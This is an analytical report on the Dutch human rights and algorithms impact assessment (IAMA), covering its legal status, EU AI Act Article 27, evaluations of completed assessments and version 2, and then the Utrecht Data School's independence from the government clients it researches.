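In March 2022 two members of parliament, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz, asked the government to require the assessment (IAMA) before any use of algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible (*Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2022). The House of Representatives adopted the motion on 5 April (ECNL, *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, 2022). According to the IT magazine Computable, a large majority supported a second motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz in 2023, which asked central government to enter high-risk algorithms in the public Algorithm Register and subject them to IAMA.

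These motions were requests to the government and created no legal duty, but they were easy to mistake for law. Utrecht University's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met verplicht gebruik Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2022) says in its title that the House had agreed to compulsory use, and Bron writes that legislation will require IAMA.

In a letter to the Senate, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Eerste Kamer, 2025), State Secretary van Marum wrote that public bodies are themselves responsible for judging how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. Central government agreed in 2022 to assess these effects for new high-risk AI systems, using IAMA or a similar instrument, and the ministry recommends IAMA more widely. IAMA is therefore not compulsory. Van Marum was exploring a more binding rule for specific types of algorithm and promised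 the Senate a decision before the end of 2026.

A legal duty to carry out some assessment of this kind will come from the EU. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Before they use a high-risk AI system, they must describe:

- the process in which they will use it;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
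- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

Article 27 does not prescribe IAMA, and the European AI Office is developing its own template.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, the date in van Marum's letter, but the EU postponed it shortly beforehand. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the sections of the Act that include Article 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator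 AKOS, gives the same date.

Even then, the duty will cover only some of the algorithms for which IAMA is suitable. Version 2 is also for "impactful algorithms", which either have direct legal consequences for people or organisations or influence how government categorises them. The scan car fits this description because it leads to fines, but it is probably not on the EU's high-risk list. If it isn't, a municipality could still choose not to assess the scan car's effect on equality.

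### Two evaluations

Between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, the School and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government IT group, guided public bodies through 15 human rights assessments (IAMAs) for the ministry. The Centre for Digital Humanities reports that participants were always pleasantly surprised by the process and the outcome. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), summarising the School's 2024 report, note that participants had been sceptical beforehand. Participants found that the IAMA prompted discussion and helped them learn from other experts.

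They also found it long and wanted fewer questions. Getting everyone together was difficult, and participants often did not know when an answer was good enough. Many organisations could not tell when they needed an IAMA, according to Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*, so the report recommended a quick scan to help them decide. Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst used the same 15 cases for a journal article in 2025. Centre for Digital Humanities' *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School* describes the article as practical advice for people who guide an assessment and says it calls for an informal community to share experience.

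This work is useful for understanding how sessions go and where they get stuck. It is weaker evidence that the assessments were good, because the facilitators were describing sessions they had led themselves, using an instrument the School had helped make.

Blijden and colleagues, from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, instead examined ten completed version 1 assessments from five organisations. The algorithms assessed ranged from simple decision trees to generative AI. The ministry also commissioned this study and invited dozens of organisations to take part, but it did not see the assessments.

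The researchers scored all 570 answers. They rated an answer complete if it addressed every element of the question with reasons that a reader could follow, and sufficient if it named the main elements without clear support. An incomplete answer was missing, irrelevant or left out elements of the question. They could not score some answers, mostly because the text was unreadable in the PDF's boxes. The results by part were:

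| Part | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten assessments were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords. The differences were greatest in Part 4, where some teams argued every answer at length and others gave hardly any reasons. The 35 per cent in Part 4 is about 25 of 70 answers.

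If anything, the scores are generous. The researchers gave credit for something an IAMA left out if the organisation's privacy assessment covered it. Part 3 scored best, but several teams answered the question about how open they could be about their algorithm with "very open", and the researchers nearly always rated answers to that question as at least sufficient.

Some of the difficulties in Part 4 started earlier. In three assessments, it was unclear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made it hard to judge whether the algorithm was necessary. Teams left the necessity test unfinished more often than any other, mainly because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to limit the harm. Some teams defended an algorithm's effectiveness only by saying that it improved on the old procedure.

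Teams also tended to answer from the organisation's point of view, even when the question was about citizens. Discussions of Part 4 sometimes drifted to how the algorithm would benefit fundamental rights. Interviewees said that the multidisciplinary discussion worked fairly well for the earlier parts but was less useful for Part 4. Participants in the DEDA workshops seem to have considered citizens more readily, perhaps because the School's moderators encouraged them to.

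A lack of legal expertise probably explains much of the weakness in Part 4. The organisations also supplied six privacy assessments, all of them reasonable to excellent, even when the accompanying IAMA was hasty. Officials know data protection law better, and regulators publish guidance on it but little comparable guidance exists for other fundamental rights. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford an outside specialist.

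Four of the five had someone to guide the process, but this person mainly helped run the sessions, and Blijden and colleagues could not always link that help to the quality of the answers. The moderators the School offers for IAMA may therefore improve the discussion without improving the legal reasoning.

Participation in the study was voluntary, and organisations that trusted their own work were probably more willing to share it, so the average assessment may be worse than these ten. Ten assessments are also too few to support percentages for Dutch government as a whole. The researchers checked only whether answers fitted the questions and the rest of the document, not whether they were true, so a well-argued but false answer could have counted as complete.

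The two evaluations are compatible, because a good discussion can still produce a poor document. All five organisations in the second study also said that IAMA had started an ethical discussion, which they had previously had much less or not at all, but some insights from it were never recorded on the form. A resident who is wrongly fined took no part in that discussion and would have to rely on the document, which organisations are very reluctant to share.

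### What version 2 changed

Version 2 appeared in February 2026, after Blijden and colleagues had finished their draft, so they did not assess it. Gerards, Muis and Vankan wrote it with Julia Straatman and Max Boiten, and Schäfer is no longer among the authors. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA)*, by the research firm Dialogic, says that the firm developed it with the university. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes the new version as simplified. Most of the explanation is now in the separate guidance, and icons mark the questions that correspond to Article 27.

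Version 2 of the assessment has 68 numbered questions, 11 more than version 1. Teams can skip some that do not apply to their type of algorithm, and nine more if specific law has already settled the human rights question, but they must still answer at least 55. Part 2 shrank from 23 questions to 18, while Part 4 grew from 7 to 16, which fits Blijden and colleagues' advice to concentrate on Part 4.

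Other changes address weaknesses in the old assessments. Six of the ten did not explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished, so the form now has separate boxes for development, use and maintenance. The guidance explains bias with examples, which should help teams that confuse it with poor data quality. To bring in the citizen's perspective, Part 3 includes questions about which groups the algorithm affects, what risks it creates for them, and whether they have a say or can opt out. The guidance also suggests involving interest groups or citizens' representatives.

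The form is still a PDF with text boxes, and it has no quick scan. Some of its references are confusing. The question about harm to people refers to the list of values that the algorithm serves, and the instructions for Part 4 stress the importance of a section 4.6 that does not exist. More seriously, most of the organisations in the Hooghiemstra study had no human rights lawyer, although Gerards and colleagues consider a lawyer who can research fundamental rights indispensable for Part 4.

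## Can researchers stay independent of the governments they work with?

The School helped write IAMA, has trained more than 250 government employees to use it, and studies how they use it. Schäfer considers such overlapping roles an advantage. He argues that researchers learn things inside government that outside critics cannot, and that they can help officials do better instead of commenting on their mistakes afterwards.

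### The case for closeness

Universities usually give three reasons for working with outside organisations: society needs academic expertise, students learn from the experience, and research can do some good. In the opening chapter of their 2024 book, Schäfer and colleagues object that all three assume academics produce knowledge and then hand it over. They add a fourth reason, the "epistemic impetus": collaboration itself produces knowledge that a distant observer would miss.

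The School's fieldwork supports this. For example, the data protection officer who rejected a project after a DEDA workshop would probably not have said so in a policy document. The DataWorkplace's researchers saw how conflicting agendas and power differences within an organisation affected its response to new technology. Schäfer adds that people know more than they can put into words, so researchers sometimes have to use the same tools as officials to understand the officials' work.

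The evidence that closeness changes practice is more mixed. In *Investigating the Datafied Society*, Schäfer, van Es and Muis (2023) report that a School study of bias in job websites' search algorithms immediately led to changes. But researchers can often test a website from the outside, so this is weak evidence about working inside government. In an Aarhus University interview, *Mirko Schäfer*, Schäfer mentions that a Finnish government agency has introduced DEDA and that Norway's guidelines on preventing discrimination in AI draw on IAMA. These are better examples because the School could hardly have designed either instrument without knowing how officials work. They show that governments want the instruments, though not that the instruments improve decisions.

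### What the integrity code requires

The 2018 Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity covers both applied and fundamental research, including joint research by public and private bodies, according to Open Universiteit's *Clear standards*. It does not require researchers to avoid clients. NWO-I's *Principles, standards and measures* lists the code's five principles as honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility.

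The code requires researchers to be independent in how they design, carry out and report a study, but not necessarily in choosing its subject or question. They must not let commercial or political considerations influence their choice of method or assessment of the data. A municipality may therefore ask the School to study burglary but may not steer the analysis towards a convenient answer. Researchers must also name whoever commissioned or paid for the work and be open about the role of outside parties.

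Schäfer says that the School follows the code strictly, but that such guidelines often do not cover the problems raised by outside partners, data from many sources, and students. The School has therefore added its own rules. It insists on the right to publish, gives its managers a veto, and avoids depending on any one partner. Students and partners also use DEDA to review their own projects.

Most of these rules help the School refuse or leave a bad project. They do less to stop researchers from gradually becoming more forgiving of partners they enjoy working with, even when nobody asks for anything improper. The national academy of sciences (KNAW) recognises this kind of risk in *Research integrity*, which notes that public authorities and others are commissioning more research and that researchers may become "entangled" with them.

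### Money

In 2019, Schäfer and van Schie denied that dependence on paying partners was the School's main problem. They pointed to its careful choice of partners, its clear rules for working with them, and its finances. The School kept enough money available to run its practical course with one partner instead of three, so it was under little pressure to accept a project just for the income.

By 2023 Schäfer and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that relying only on contract research would create "unwanted financial dependencies" and bias the School towards problems currently emerging in the field. They credited the School's independence to the university, which pays for some of its running costs and research time.

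The two statements are compatible, because the School has never relied on fees alone, but they explain its independence differently. The 2019 explanation is mostly the School's own rules and finances, while the 2023 explanation is university funding, which the School does not control. If the university cut its contribution, the School would need more projects and would be less able to turn them down. Schäfer seems to accept this, since he told ten Berge in *Engaged research and teaching respond to urgency and needs* that outside income cannot replace basic funding or make up for budget cuts.

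Schäfer also argues that ordinary research funding makes researchers dependent on grant committees and the university hierarchy. He admits that he has been very unsuccessful with grant applications. He has a fair point about who decides what gets studied, but a municipality has a stake in what a study finds about it, and a grant committee usually does not.

The School's refusals are reassuring up to a point. Besides the bank and the US Department of Homeland Security, Schäfer mentions three others:

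- a project commissioned by Google, whose conditions would have limited academic freedom;
- a data warehouse that wanted indicators of money laundering, although the School had no legal right to inspect the transactions;
- a medical startup whose data the School did not understand well enough.

None of these was a Dutch public body, though Schäfer presents them as only a few examples. Refusing a startup is also much easier than refusing a ministry. Having many small projects protects the School from any single client. But its government clients know each other and share an association, VNG, so a reputation for embarrassing municipalities could lose the School far more than one contract.

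The risk is also greater for some employees than for others. The School's academic staff are on the university's payroll, but the School uses project income to hire researchers and extend contracts, so a junior researcher with doubts about a client may have more to lose. They may also have less power to act, since only the management team has a veto.

### Complicit experts and honest brokers

Siffels and colleagues write that their work with municipalities makes them "complicit", because they help shape the data projects they study. They also charge for the workshops. Later in the chapter they compare themselves to honest brokers, the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who set out the options available to policymakers without choosing one.

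Moderators can charge a fee and still act as honest brokers, because the municipality pays the same whatever the group decides. It is harder for them to keep all the options open, including abandoning the project, as an honest broker must. Siffels and colleagues found it difficult to get participants to consider this option when they had come only because they had to. The moderators also do more than present options, because helping participants recognise an ethical issue involves giving an expert opinion on what counts as one.

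Schäfer recommends a "technique of suspended judgement", a phrase he borrows from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. This can mean holding back criticism that would end a conversation too soon, which is sensible for an interviewer who wants to understand how officials think. But if a moderator keeps quiet about a project's worst problem, the client has to choose without knowing about it. It matters a great deal whether the criticism comes later, and outsiders can rarely check.

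The School's larger aims do not fit the role of honest broker very well either. Schäfer told ten Berge that its work must produce "a real change" in the organisations it works for. He calls its members action researchers, not activists. The School is probably best described as trying to be an honest broker on individual projects while advocating a particular way of making decisions. It wants officials to discuss ethical problems, write down their reasons and use instruments such as its own.

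Rob Kitchin, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, avoids this tension by not claiming to be neutral. In his chapter of the 2024 book, he calls himself an "advocate-researcher". He argues that someone who wants a particular policy should help write it, because academic criticism alone usually has little influence outside universities. One of his projects, the All-Island Research Observatory, began in 2005 with €68,000 from a body that manages EU programmes. The observatory produced comparable data for both sides of the Irish border and lobbied public bodies to cooperate and publish their data.

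Kitchin also helped build a dashboard of city data with Dublin City Council. No money passed between the university and the local authorities. The researchers contributed time, expertise and resources and in return gained access to key staff for interviews, so they still had an interest in staying on good terms with the authorities.

When Kitchin loses an argument, he puts his objection on record in minutes, blog posts, interviews or articles. These records give readers a way to check his independence that they lack when a moderator keeps criticism private. He usually stays involved, and accepts some policies he considers poor, because he does not want to be "frozen out", but he would leave if he could not tolerate a decision.

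Kitchin was surprised to find that officials accept criticism if it is constructive, has evidence behind it and helps advance their overall agenda. The last condition leaves little room for a researcher to say that the agenda itself is wrong, for example that a municipality should not try to predict which residents will get into debt.

René König, Payal Arora and Usha Raman think researchers have given up on neutrality too quickly. They accept that nobody is completely neutral, but they worry that researchers who judge their work by its political value will care less about the truth, and that weak research will not help the political causes they support. They propose "reflexive neutrality", in which researchers treat neutrality as an ideal they can't reach but can get closer to by continually examining their values, biases and methods.

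Their example is Wikipedia, whose editors constantly discuss what a neutral point of view requires. The editors still favour science over conspiracy theories, a bias that König and his co-authors consider justified. They also warn against idealising people outside the university. In their own research on women's work in countries such as India and Bangladesh, the public was often part of the problem. The School's partners are not hostile in this way, but officials who know a project well usually also have a stake in it.

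König and his co-authors admit that they do not know how to put reflexive neutrality into practice. Dutch politicians have raised a related question about the integrity code. Cursor's *New code of conduct for researchers* reports that the national academy has presented a draft of a new code for public comment. In April 2026, Keijzer and Boomsma proposed in *Motie van de leden Keijzer en Boomsma* that the government press the academy to restore objectivity and truth-finding as explicit norms. Naming these norms would make the ideal clearer, but a moderator would still have to decide when to speak up.

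### Who sets the agenda

"I no longer determine my own research agenda," Schäfer told ten Berge. He said that it now depends partly on society's urgent questions, and that this has made his research broader, more concrete and more relevant.

However, these questions mostly reach the School through organisations that can pay for research. Schäfer says that small municipalities often have no time or money for it. Residents also have urgent questions, such as whether their city should use an algorithm, but they do not commission projects. The integrity code allows clients to choose the question. Each study can therefore be sound while the research as a whole covers how to carry out data projects much more than whether government should have them.

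Clients also decide who attends a DEDA workshop. Siffels and colleagues take the make-up of the group into account in their notes, but they cannot know what an absent benefit claimant would have said. They also cannot observe projects that an organisation prefers not to discuss.

The School sometimes pursues ideas that its partners have not asked for. Its researchers noticed that local councillors did not see big data and AI as political issues, especially not local ones. They wanted to make the Digitale Raadgever ("digital adviser"), a cheat sheet that helps councillors ask critical questions about data projects. The municipality for which they planned it had doubts, so they tested it in other municipalities and came back with the results. This is a good example of independence, because the product helps elected politicians scrutinise the officials with whom the School works. But the School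 had to invest in it before a client wanted it, which is easier with secure funding.

### Becoming an insider

The sociologist Daan Kolkman gives the book's most personal account of how a researcher can lose distance. In 2012 he began a doctorate on the use of computer models in government, with case studies in eight organisations. The people who worked with the models kept him waiting, and one asked whether he was a journalist looking for dirt. He twice had to sign an agreement not to publish his findings for five years.

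Kolkman studied statistics, programming and machine learning so that these professionals would take him seriously. When his funding ran out, he became a freelance data scientist. This made access much easier, but he grew less comfortable with harsh criticism of his new colleagues, and with defending them too. He worries that he is no longer distant enough to be a "moral counterweight". He also admits that some people he works with may not know he is studying them, because their organisations want him for his technical skills.

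In his research, Kolkman did not see the secrecy, recklessness or ill intent that other writers have described. Critics who never worked with the people he studied may have exaggerated, or Kolkman may have come to see the work as those people do.

A DEDA moderator who meets a client for one afternoon has little time to become an insider. Students who spend months at a partner organisation are more likely to become one, although weekly contact with the School probably helps them keep some distance. In their chapter on the DataWorkplace, Ettlinger, Schäfer, Meijer and Branderhorst acknowledge that close relationships can make it harder to remain objective, but they observed no effect on the quality of the research. This is weak reassurance, since researchers who had lost their distance would be unlikely to notice the effect.

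Some of the DataWorkplace's students go straight into jobs in government or consultancy. Schäfer is pleased that the School's former students take its ideas with them. But a student may have to write a critical report about a possible future employer.

Closeness can also harm the people who give researchers access. At one company, a student project revealed that the School's contact had failed to get other departments to cooperate, and his employer ended his contract. Schäfer uses this case to illustrate that researchers may be "complicit in undesirable ways". The School had evidently not shielded its contact from an unwelcome finding, but it had not foreseen the consequences for him.

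These authors are all fairly sympathetic to the School. Their chapters appear in a book that two of its leaders co-edited, and Arora and Kolkman both work at Utrecht University. The accounts of the School's safeguards come from its own staff.

### Evaluating their own instruments

The School's researchers also judge instruments that they helped make. The conference paper *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects* (Muis, Schäfer and Straatman, 2024) assesses how Dutch public bodies use impact assessments, including IAMA. Some of its evidence comes from IAMAs that the researchers carried out with the organisations concerned. Their involvement gives them rare knowledge of the instrument, but also a strong reason to hope that it works.

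Despite this conflict of interest, School researchers have criticised central government while taking commissions from it. The same paper criticises the government's public register of algorithms for its "flawed promise of transparency". School researchers also reported the ethics washing in DEDA workshops and found that most DataWorkplace instruments were not in use. They would find it harder to conclude that DEDA itself had failed, because it brings in fees and gives them access to organisations.

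The ministry has a similar conflict, because it commissioned both IAMA and the two evaluations of it. Outside consultants did the more independent evaluation, and they found weak human rights reasoning because they examined the completed forms. Outside readers therefore need access to those forms, not only to the people who took part.

### The value of a university's name

A university can make a project look more trustworthy without approving it. Kitchin observes that local organisations appreciate how a university's involvement affects their reputation. Kolkman attended meetings where he was introduced as an academic expert reviewing the computer model, although he was there to study how people used it.

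The School also benefits from its reputation for expertise. Schäfer advises researchers to offer a tool or service because it lets them arrive as experts. The university has a stand at Overheid 360°, a trade fair for public management, as a "knowledge partner" among commercial exhibitors. Rotterdam's municipal audit office has recommended the School's tools to public bodies that start working with algorithms. As these tools become better known, people can more easily mistake a completed session for an endorsement.

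Siffels and colleagues say they need to watch for organisations using DEDA to win public support for a project. Moderators warn that a session does not approve anything, but this does not solve the problem, because the residents and councillors a municipality later wants to reassure were usually not there to hear it. A contract that forbade partners to present a session as approval would offer better protection. Publishing the participants' answers would also help, because outsiders could see which problems they found and what they decided to do about them.
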